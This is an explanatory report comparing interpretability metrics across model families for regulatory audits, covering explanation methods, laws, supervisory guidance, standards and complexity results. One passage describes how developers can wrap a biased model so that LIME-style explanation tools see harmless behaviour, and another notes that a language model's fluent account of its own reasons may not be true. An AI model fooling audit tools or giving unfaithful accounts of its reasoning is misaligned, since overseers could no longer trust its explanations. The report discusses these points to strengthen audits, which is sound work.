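# Comparing the interpretability of different kinds of AI model for regulatory audits

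## What is an interpretability metric, and when are two scores comparable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. An interpretability metric measures some part of that numerically, such as how short an explanation is or how closely it matches what the model computed. Such metrics are useful to auditors and regulators, who oversee systems as different as a bank's credit score and a chatbot and would like to hold them to a common standard. Researchers have proposed many of them. In *Unifying VXAI* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues traced automatic tests of explanations to 362 publications and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Few of these tests come with a threshold for a good explanation, and researchers do not agree on when to use each one.

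### The model families

A model family is a group of models that share a basic design. A linear model multiplies each input, or feature, by a fixed weight and adds up the results; many credit scores work this way. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point that gives the output. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees.

The remaining families are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units. A convolutional network (CNN) scans an image with small filters and builds larger patterns out of smaller ones. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are fragments of text or, in a vision transformer, square patches of an image. It then computes how much each token should draw on every other, a step called attention. Linear-attention models replace this step with one that takes less computation.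 State space models instead carry a fixed-size running summary along the sequence. Most large language models are transformers, though some use state space layers or a mixture of the two.

People can read some of these models directly. The weights of a small linear score, or the tests in a shallow tree, are the explanation. For a large neural network, somebody has to use a separate procedure after training to produce one. A model's family alone does not determine whether people can read it directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter.

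Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that directly readable models differ in principle from models explained after the fact. An after-the-fact explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user may not know which ones. Such explanations can still be useful, but a score based on one applies to an approximation of the model, while a score for a directly readable model applies to the model itself.

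### How the main explanation methods work

Most methods in common use produce an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Several are model-agnostic, meaning they need only inputs and outputs, so they run on any model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses of the idea together under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of one case one at a time, and records how far each moves the expected output. When features interact, the order matters, so the method averages over all possible orders. The resulting scores add up exactly to the gap between this case and the average. They also have a property called consistency: if a model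 changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have it. For a linear model whose features vary independently, the whole procedure collapses to one line:

score of a feature = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, randomly switches off parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. This explanation can only cover the parts that LIME switches off. For example, if a classifier labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of image regions won't show that the tone is the reason.

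Masking methods are simpler still. Occlusion slides a grey or blank patch across an image and records how far the model's confidence drops at each position. RISE applies thousands of random masks, and a pixel scores highly if the model's confidence stays high when that pixel is visible. Both scores depend on the baseline, the value that replaces the masked pixels.

Other methods require access to the model's weights and internal activations (white-box access). Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Two refinements are integrated gradients, which adds up these sensitivities along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the image. Class activation maps are coarser. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the best-known version for CNNs. This method uses the gradients flowing into the final convolutional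 layer to weight that layer's feature maps, then sums the maps into a heatmap of the regions that supported a given class.

Attention-based methods use the attention matrices of a transformer. Attention rollout estimates how much each patch contributed to the final summary token. It multiplies the matrices layer by layer, mixing in at each step the share of information that bypasses attention. The method is strictly architecture-specific, since a CNN has no attention matrices.

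### What the metrics measure

Faithfulness, which some sources call fidelity or correctness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. It attracts the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups that Dembinsky and colleagues identified targeting it directly. A common test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checks how far the output falls. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that a model that uses race can mimic one that does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

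Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes in ways that should not matter. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish this from repeatability, which requires a method to give the same explanation when it is run twice on the same input. Methods that rely on random sampling can fail this requirement.

Complexity is the size of the explanation or of the model. Rudin recommends sparsity, meaning a small number of active parts, as a measure for tabular data because, she argues, people can handle only about seven items at once. She adds that sparsity does not suit every domain.

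An explanation is useful to a person if they can do something better with it than without it, such as predict the model's output or catch its errors. Usefulness depends on the audience, and measuring it requires experiments with people. A convincing explanation can mislead the people in these experiments, and a reader who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is flawed.

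Disclosure, meaning what a company reveals about its model, is separate from all of these properties. Rudin notes that "black box" can mean either a function too complicated for anyone to understand or a function that its owner keeps secret. A company could publish every weight of a large neural network without helping the public understand any single decision, and a lender could keep a three-line scoring rule secret. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observed in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that giving people a short list of reasons appeals to businesses partly because it spares them from disclosing the model. An index that grades companies on their documentation therefore measures disclosure and should not be read as a ranking of how explainable their models are.

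### Three conditions for comparing scores

Suppose an auditor has a score of 0.8 for one model and 0.6 for another. The difference is meaningful only if the measure applies to both models, is unaffected by differences unrelated to interpretability, and is used to answer the same audit question in both cases.

A measure may not apply to every model being compared. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, one CNN and seven from the vision transformer family. Attention rollout worked on only one of the eight, and the other six transformers lack the summary token from which the method reads its result. AttnLRP, another attention-based method, had published rules only for that same model. The software could have applied generic rules to the others, but the researchers left those results blank, reasoning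 that a poor score would reflect the wrong algorithm rather than the model. Leaving such results blank seems right for an audit too.

Scores are also hard to compare when one of the models is directly readable. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the separate model it explains, so it doesn't apply to a model that is its own explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using ordinary predictive performance instead in such cases. Giving the readable model a perfect faithfulness score would not make it comparable with the neural network, because the perfect score would be true by definition, while the network's 0.8 was measured in an experiment. Complexity scores are hard to compare across model types too. Ribeiro and colleagues measure complexity as depth for a tree and as the number of non-zero weights for a linear model, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

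Irrelevant differences are mostly in scale. Gradient methods give positive and negative scores, whereas Grad-CAM gives only positive ones, and the raw numbers can differ enormously in size. Nishankar and colleagues therefore dropped the signs and rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. Resolution also varies. On several of their models, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, while a gradient map has a value for every pixel. A metric that rewards fine detail or smoothness would partly measure the heatmap's resolution.

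The models' outputs differ in scale too. When pixels are deleted, an overconfident network's confidence will fall by a different amount from a less confident network's, even if both rely on the same evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, concluded for this reason that the usual step-by-step deletion tests cannot be used to compare models. *EvalAttAI* (2023) tried a partial remedy, rescaling each model's results so that deleting pixels at random always scored one.

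Normalising scores can discard useful information. Dropping the signs of attributions, for example, makes heatmaps comparable but removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Hesse and colleagues found that attributions that kept their signs were often more faithful. An auditor who normalises scores should report the method used and check whether a different method changes the ranking.

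The requirement of a common question is the easiest to overlook, because two measures can share a name. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a test by Ding and Koehn that compares a model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to mimic it, and treats close agreement as a sign of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require such agreement, because two models can reach the same answer by different reasoning. Two teams' "consistency" scores may therefore measure quite different things.

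### One applicant, two models

When a US lender refuses credit, it must give its main reasons. The official commentary on the rule, as the Federal Reserve publishes it, doesn't require any one method for finding those reasons in a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. It can also use another method that produces substantially similar results.

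For example, a linear score might have five features. It adds one point per $1,000 of income, six per year in the current job and two per year of credit history. It subtracts ten points per late payment and one per percentage point of the debt-to-income ratio. The pass mark is 15, and the applicant has 3 points.

| Feature | Applicant | Points | Points below average, all applicants | Points below average, applicants just above the pass mark |
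|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Time in job | 1 year | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Late payments | 2 | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt relative to income | 35% | −35 | 5 | 0 |
| Credit history | 6 years | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 49 | 15 |

The main reason for refusal is time in the job when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but late payments when the comparison is with those who barely passed. Both answers follow the commentary. SHAP would give the same values as the all-applicants column, except for the sign, because the points an applicant falls below average on a feature equal the feature's weight times the distance from its average value.

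A third approach is to give a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal one as the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. Our applicant needs 12 more points, which means $12,000 more income or two more years in the job. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender converts between them. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender that, based on its data, equates a year of work with $5,000 of income, and a competitor that equates it with $10,000. On the first scale $12,000 counts as 2.4 years, so time in the job is the smaller change. On the second it counts as 1.2 years, so the explanation would cite income instead.

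Suppose a second lender refuses the same person using a three-level tree. The tree checks, in order, whether the applicant has an income below $45,000, at least two late payments, and less than two years in their job, and it refuses only those who meet all three conditions. It awards no points per factor, so neither of the commentary's calculations is possible.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found only two existing ways to explain a single prediction from a tree. One is to report the path, which here lists three conditions without ranking them. The other is the Saabas method, which follows the path and credits each test with the change it makes to the average output (*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, 2018). If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, the chance of refusal is 1/8 at the top of the tree and rises to 1/4,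 1/2 and finally 1 as each condition is met. So income gets a credit of 1/8, late payments 1/4 and time in the job 1/2.

Time in the job looks like the main reason only because the tree tests it last. If the income test came last instead, income would look like the main reason, although the tree would still refuse the same people. Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging over all orders, and they give each condition an equal credit of 7/24.

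An auditor can compare the two models by computing Shapley values for both and expressing each value as a share of the gap between this applicant and the average one. Under the linear score, time in the job accounts for 37% of the gap and late payments for 20%. Under the tree, each accounts for a third. These shares show what set the applicant apart from the average, but not what would have helped the applicant get the loan. With one late payment instead of two, the tree would have approved the loan, while the linear score would have reached only 13 points and led to another refusal.

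## Do laws, supervisors or technical standards name a metric?

The applicant our two lenders refused would be entitled to an explanation under both EU and US law, but neither sets a score that the explanation must reach. Bank supervisors in the US and Canada expect institutions to examine how understandable their models are, but let them choose the measure. Technical standards are somewhat more specific. One grades systems from 0 to 5, although it mostly grades the information people receive about a system and barely assesses the model itself. Singapore's official test kit runs named calculations but has no pass mark.

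### Laws that require reasons

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to explain high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to make it transparent enough for the deployer (here, the bank) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions, with whatever information the system can give to help explain its output. Article 86 gives applicants the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

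Neither article contains a metric or a threshold. The transparency required depends on what the bank's staff need to use the output, so a provider could reasonably supply weights and averages for a linear score and something quite different for a neural network. The Act does not sort systems by model family either. How a system was made matters more. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules that people wrote, so the three-level tree would probably fall outside the Act if a loan officer had written it, and could fall inside if an algorithm had learned the same three tests from data. Separate documentation duties apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. These duties depend on the range of tasks a model can perform, and would be the same for a state space model as for a transformer.

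The Article 13 duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, so it is less clear whether it is postponed too. Since it covers only high-risk systems, applicants may get little from it before the other duties start.

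An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people in the EU the right to meaningful information about the logic behind significant automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified what that means in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling's central passage, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

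That wording in effect requires a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of a procedure the company did not use would not satisfy it. The court set no test for faithfulness. It did not require companies to disclose the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes, and it did not consider a complex formula alone an intelligible explanation. In the full judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For our applicant, that would be a counterfactual, such as $12,000 more income, which a lender can look for with any family of model. But a counterfactual need not reveal the procedure that produced the result, so the court's suggestion fits its own wording only loosely.

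If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose that information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The authority may therefore see much more of a model than the applicant does.

US law requires less detail. A lender that refuses credit must state its main reasons, and it cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so the law again requires faithfulness but sets no test for it. Under the official commentary, though, the lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and it rarely needs to give more than four reasons. "Late payments" would be a complete reason in the US but probably not in Austria, because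 the customer there has to learn enough about the procedure to dispute the result.

Of these laws, the US rules come closest to naming a calculation, because the commentary describes two. Both need a system that awards points, so a lender using the tree would have to rely on the third option, which is another method with substantially similar results. But the tree has no points-based results to compare with. "Substantially similar" is vague even for a linear score, since it could mean the same main reason or the same four reasons in any order. Researchers have begun to test how well explanation tools find such reasons for different lending models.

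### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are instead concerned with whether the bank understands its own models. A lender can lose a lot of money on a flawed model even if every refused applicant receives an accurate letter.

In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, in a passage on how a bank's reviewers can check that a model's design is sound. For some models it may be important to evaluate the theory behind the design, while for others interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The agencies do not define these measures or list the models that need them. They probably had theory in mind for regressions and interpretability measures for complex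 machine learning. If so, they expect the form of evidence to vary with the model family and did not aim for a common scale.

The guidance also has little force. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies considered them too new and fast-changing to include. It also excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a tree ensemble that scores borrowers but not a chatbot that answers their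 questions. A transformer could be covered or excluded, depending on whether the bank uses it to flag suspicious payments or to write letters.

Banks must still govern the excluded systems, but they can choose their own rules for doing so. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. The agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's consultancy report *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

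Canada has no such exclusion. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's banks and insurers, and its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI's accompanying *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline applies to all models, whatever their technology, and prohibits none. A bank's chatbot could therefore come under model-risk guidance in Toronto when it would not in New York.

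E-23 covers explainability at the design, review and deployment stages. Before a bank builds an AI model, the model's owner should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a black-box model needs other controls. The bank then sets explainability requirements for its developers. These may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. An independent reviewer evaluates the model's level of explainability for its intended use and confirms that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". When the model goes live, the bank reviews the requirements again and gives explanations to the people who need them.

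OSFI wants "clear, measurable criteria" for each dimension of a model's risk rating and defined thresholds for poor performance, but it gives no measure or minimum level for explainability. Two banks could therefore set different explainability requirements for the same model and both pass review. Respondents to the consultation had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI replied in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that it had added some to the final version.

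### Standards that define explainability

Standards bodies have done more to define what a metric would have to capture. At NIST, the US government's measurement institute, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
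- The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- The system works only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

The third principle, which they call explanation accuracy, is faithfulness under another name. The principles are voluntary and apply to every AI technique.

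In 2021 researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues reviewed the candidates without choosing one. Besides the usual deletion test, these included retraining the model after the deletion, and adding noise to the input to measure how much the explanation changed. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing the fourth principle. The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that five years later there are many more candidates but still no agreed metric.

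Two comments on NIST's draft show why a single metric for all model families would be hard to write. Carter, replying for Google in *Comments on Draft NISTIR 8312*, said that an explanation that correctly reflected how all 175 billion weights in the language model GPT-3 interact would be incomprehensible to people. Haga, in *Comments on Draft NISTIR 8312*, raised a similar problem with regressions that have thousands of variables, which, as Ribeiro and colleagues had noted, people cannot be expected to follow. NIST's final version acknowledges that a more accurate explanation may be harder to understand, and allows flexibility in how people measure accuracy.

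The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025), so a system can be explainable to an engineer but not to a customer. The specification is guidance and catalogues explanation methods, with separate classes for directly readable models and for methods that depend on the architecture. It also includes a clause on evaluating explanations.

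An earlier draft, from March 2025, has definitions that are useful for an audit. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) give separate names to the two kinds of "black box" that Rudin distinguished. Outsiders can see only the outputs of a closed box, while an opaque box has a structure that people cannot understand. According to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

The same draft defines two properties that an auditor could try to measure in any model family. Behavioural accuracy is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. Simulatability is how well people can work out the output in their heads from the information they receive. A good result on either would not establish faithfulness, as Rudin's COMPAS example showed.

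Any measure with legal weight that appears in Europe will most likely come from the technical standards for the AI Act, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing. Their programme includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has adopted such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so a metric in it would matter far more to a lender than one in TS 6254. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* says the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because many organisations were still waiting for the standards.

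### Grading a robot toy under IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE designed its standard 7001 for comparison. The standard describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, and its introduction mentions the need to compare different systems (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained that the draft covered robots and software, including chatbots and systems that recommend loans. The draft had a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people with an interest in a system. Each level consisted of a document or feature, and the assessor only decided whether it was demonstrably there.

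The worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that recognises faces through cameras in its eyes and chats with a child through a cloud service.

| Group | What RoboTED provides | Level | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual for parents (level 1) and an interactive online guide (level 2) | 1 and 2 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| General public | An announcement that it is a robot each time it wakes | 1 | Information about the data it collects |
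| Safety certifiers | A toy-safety certificate, plus descriptions of the system and how its maker validated it | 2 | A high-level model or simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements | 2 | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | An ethical risk assessment | 2 | Processes of ethical governance |

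RoboTED's result is this set of levels, with no overall score. Averaging them would be meaningless, because the five scales measure different things and the users' levels do not build on each other, so a designer may offer the interactive guide without the manual. Winfield and colleagues also warn against just calling a system compliant, since a system needs only level 1 for a single group to comply. The levels a system should reach depend on its risks. Their second example, a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, has to log its high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

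Suppose a language model produces RoboTED's conversation, and the manufacturer replaces it with a short script of fixed replies. A programmer could read the whole script in an afternoon, but none of the levels in the table would change as long as the manufacturer updated the documents. The levels therefore apply to both versions without being distorted by differences in design, but they measure what people are told, which is closer to disclosure than to interpretability.

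The kind of model matters more at the higher levels. Level 4 for accident investigators requires a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. A scripted toy could log the rule it followed, but a neural network has no such rule, so its maker would have to log the output of some explanation method. The draft requires information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, but it has no metric for checking whether a logged reason is faithful. In 2021, the "why did you just do that?" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer that question fluently, but it is difficult to find out whether the answer is true.

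### What government test kits calculate

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a set of checklists and a software toolkit, in 2022. An update in May 2025 extended the checklists to generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 106 checks under 11 principles. Fifteen of the checks concern transparency and one concerns explainability.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists three explainability tests that the toolkit can run. One computes Shapley values. Another, the partial dependence plot, sets one feature to the same value for every case in the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The third, accumulated local effects, adds up the changes in prediction over small intervals of a feature.

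Both of our lenders could run these tests. For the linear score, the partial dependence plot for income is a straight line that rises by one point per $1,000. For the tree, if half of all applicants meet each condition independently, the plot is a step, with a 25% chance of refusal for incomes below $45,000 and zero from there up. An auditor can learn from this that with $5,000 more income and nothing else changed, our applicant would still fail the linear score but would get the loan from the tree. But one plot is in points and the other in probabilities, and neither measures how easy the model is to understand.

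All three explainability tests are for tabular data. The toolkit also accepts image classifiers and can test how well they handle blurred pictures, but not how explainable they are. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) makes clear that companies do not pass or fail.

Other governments require or recommend such tests for their own departments. In the UK, CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) presents a framework that includes explainability among the qualities to test, and notes that rule-based systems, predictive models and generative chatbots need different approaches. Australia makes testing compulsory for its agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* tells them to test explainability "as per the requirements", which suggests that the standard can differ between systems.

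### Flexible duties or fixed measures?

There is good reason to leave the measure open, because different audiences need different explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. Both explanations may be good, but a fixed score for detail would penalise the simpler one, and a fixed score for brevity would penalise the more detailed one. Similarly, an engineer who has to repair a credit model needs a different explanation from an applicant it turned down.

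A fixed measure could also become outdated. SR 11-7 was issued in 2011 and lasted fifteen years, but it could not have named LIME or SHAP, which appeared in 2016 and 2017. If a regulation did name LIME as the official test, a dishonest lender would know which tool to fool. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on tools such as LIME, which test a model with slightly altered inputs. Developers can wrap a biased model in code that recognises those inputs and treats them differently from real cases. The explanation then looks harmless while real applicants continue to receive biased decisions.

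One argument for fixed measures is that an institution that writes its own explainability requirements can write ones its models already meet, which leaves a supervisor no common basis for comparing it with its competitors. Vague duties are also hard to follow, even for institutions that want to comply. Canadian respondents asked for more guidance on explainability, and companies in Europe were waiting for technical standards before they could fully comply with the AI Act. The EU postponed the duties for credit systems by 16 months, so bank staff will wait that much longer for the information they are due under Article 13. Fixed criteria are also easier to enforce, because two assessors will agree on whether RoboTED keeps a log but may well disagree on whether a model is "appropriately explainable".

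The objections to fixed measures apply more strongly to a universal pass mark than to a common procedure. A supervisor could require all lenders to calculate the same quantity, with the same comparison group, and report the result, without deciding in advance how good it has to be. The US commentary on credit refusals shows that regulators can write rules at this level of detail. However, it allows a choice of two comparison groups, so a lender could give our applicant either of two main reasons. Lenders could still cheat under a common procedure, though supervisors could make that harder by choosing the test cases themselves and keeping them secret. Researchers, including some at the US Food and Drug Administration, have already proposed several measures, so supervisors would not have to invent their own.

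### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who explains what to whom | Measure or threshold | Does the kind of model matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems | Provider helps deployer interpret outputs | None | Not by family, but rules that people wrote are outside the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Start date less clear | Deployer explains the system's role and the decision's main elements to the person affected | None | As for Article 13 |
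| GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it | In force | Company explains the procedure and principles it applied to the person affected | None | No |
| US rules on credit refusals | In force | Lender gives applicant its main reasons | Points below average, or a similar method; no threshold | The two named calculations need a points system |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Current guidance, not enforceable | Bank's reviewers examine the model | "Interpretability measures", without a definition | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
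| OSFI, Guideline E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Institution explains the model to its reviewers, users and others | Level of explainability that each institution sets | Covers all kinds, with extra considerations for AI |
| NIST principles, by Phillips and colleagues | Voluntary | System gives its intended audience reasons | Four principles, no chosen metric | Same principles for all |
| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | Voluntary | Depends on the audience | Guidance on evaluating explanations | Different methods for different models |
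| European standards for the AI Act | Still awaited when the EU postponed the high-risk duties | Would support the provider's duties | Could supply a measure for Article 13 | Not settled |
| IEEE, 7001 | Voluntary | Designers inform five groups | Levels 0 to 5 for information and features; level 1 for one group is enough to comply | No |
| AI Verify Foundation, toolkit | Voluntary | Company informs the readers of its test report | Shapley values, partial dependence and accumulated local effects; no pass mark | Explainability tests are for tabular models only |

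## Can one class of model be proved easier to explain than another?

For some questions, one class of model can be proved easier to explain than another. Regulators have mostly left open how to measure explainability, but computer scientists have proved that certain exact questions about a decision take a computer less work to answer if the model is linear or a tree than if it is a neural network. The ranking changes with the question, and it concerns the work of finding an explanation, not how easily people understand one. Other researchers give each model a number by counting its parts or measuring the shape of its behaviour, but it isn't always clear what the number means.

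### Explanation as a task for a computer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They treated each request for an explanation as a computing problem and compared its difficulty across classes of model. For simplicity, they considered only models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. For an applicant whom a lender has refused, their four questions are:

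- Minimum change: could the applicant reverse the refusal by changing at most k features?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k features whose current values guarantee refusal, whatever the other features are?
- Checking a reason: does one particular set of features guarantee refusal?
- Counting: if the applicant keeps certain features, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

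Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. A computer can solve a problem in the class P in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take far longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them could be used to solve all the others quickly. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

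Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another on a given question if the question has strictly lower complexity for the first class than for the second. For example, if a question is in P for trees and NP-complete for neural networks, trees are more interpretable on that question, provided P and NP differ.

### Finding the smallest change

Suppose our first lender simplifies its score to five yes-or-no features, with a pass mark of 3. The same applicant now scores −5.

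| Feature | Applicant | Points for "yes" | Gain from changing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two late payments | Yes | −5 | 5 |
| Income of at least $45,000 | No | 4 | 4 |
| At least two years in job | No | 3 | 3 |
| Debt above 30% of income | Yes | −2 | 2 |
| Credit history of at least five years | Yes | 2 | −2 |

To find the minimum change, a computer sorts the features by gain and works down the list. Fewer late payments would bring the score to 0, and adding a higher income would bring it to 4, so the answer is two changes. No other pair gains more than 9 points, so no other pair could have worked if this one had failed. With 50 features there are over a quadrillion possible sets of changes, but the computer only has to sort 50 numbers.

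Trees are easy too, because a computer can work upwards from the end points. It marks an end point 0 if reaching that point would reverse the decision and "impossible" if not. At each test, it keeps the smaller of the number from the applicant's own branch and one more than the number from the other branch. For the second lender's tree, the result at the top is a single change.

For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete by showing that networks can encode a problem already known to be hard. Imagine a town that wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. In a simplified version of their proof, the network has one input per junction, equal to 1 if the junction has a camera, and one hidden unit per street. The unit for the street between junctions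 u and v computes

max(0, 1 − u − v)

which is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if every hidden unit is 0. With no cameras it outputs "no", and the smallest change that turns this into a "yes" is the smallest number of cameras the town needs. A fast way to find minimum changes for every neural network would therefore solve vertex cover fast, and every other problem in NP with it.

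Sorting fails here because the value of each change depends on the others. Suppose streets run from a central square to three junctions, and each junction has one more street, which leads to a dead end. The square touches the most streets, so its input has the largest effect by itself. But a town that puts its first camera at the square needs four cameras to cover all six streets, while three would be enough if they were placed at the junctions.

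### Which models come out ahead

Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for the four questions:

| Question | Linear models | Trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The class coNP is like NP, except that "no" answers can be checked quickly instead of "yes" answers. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than both and that #P, which contains counting problems, is harder still. All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks. For linear models, three are easier and counting is equally hard.

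Between linear models and trees, neither is easier to explain overall. For a linear model, the same sorted list gives the minimum sufficient reason. Our applicant's late payments and low income guarantee refusal, because the score would be 0 even with the best values for everything else. In a tree, the path the applicant followed is itself a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. For a neural network, even checking one candidate is hard.

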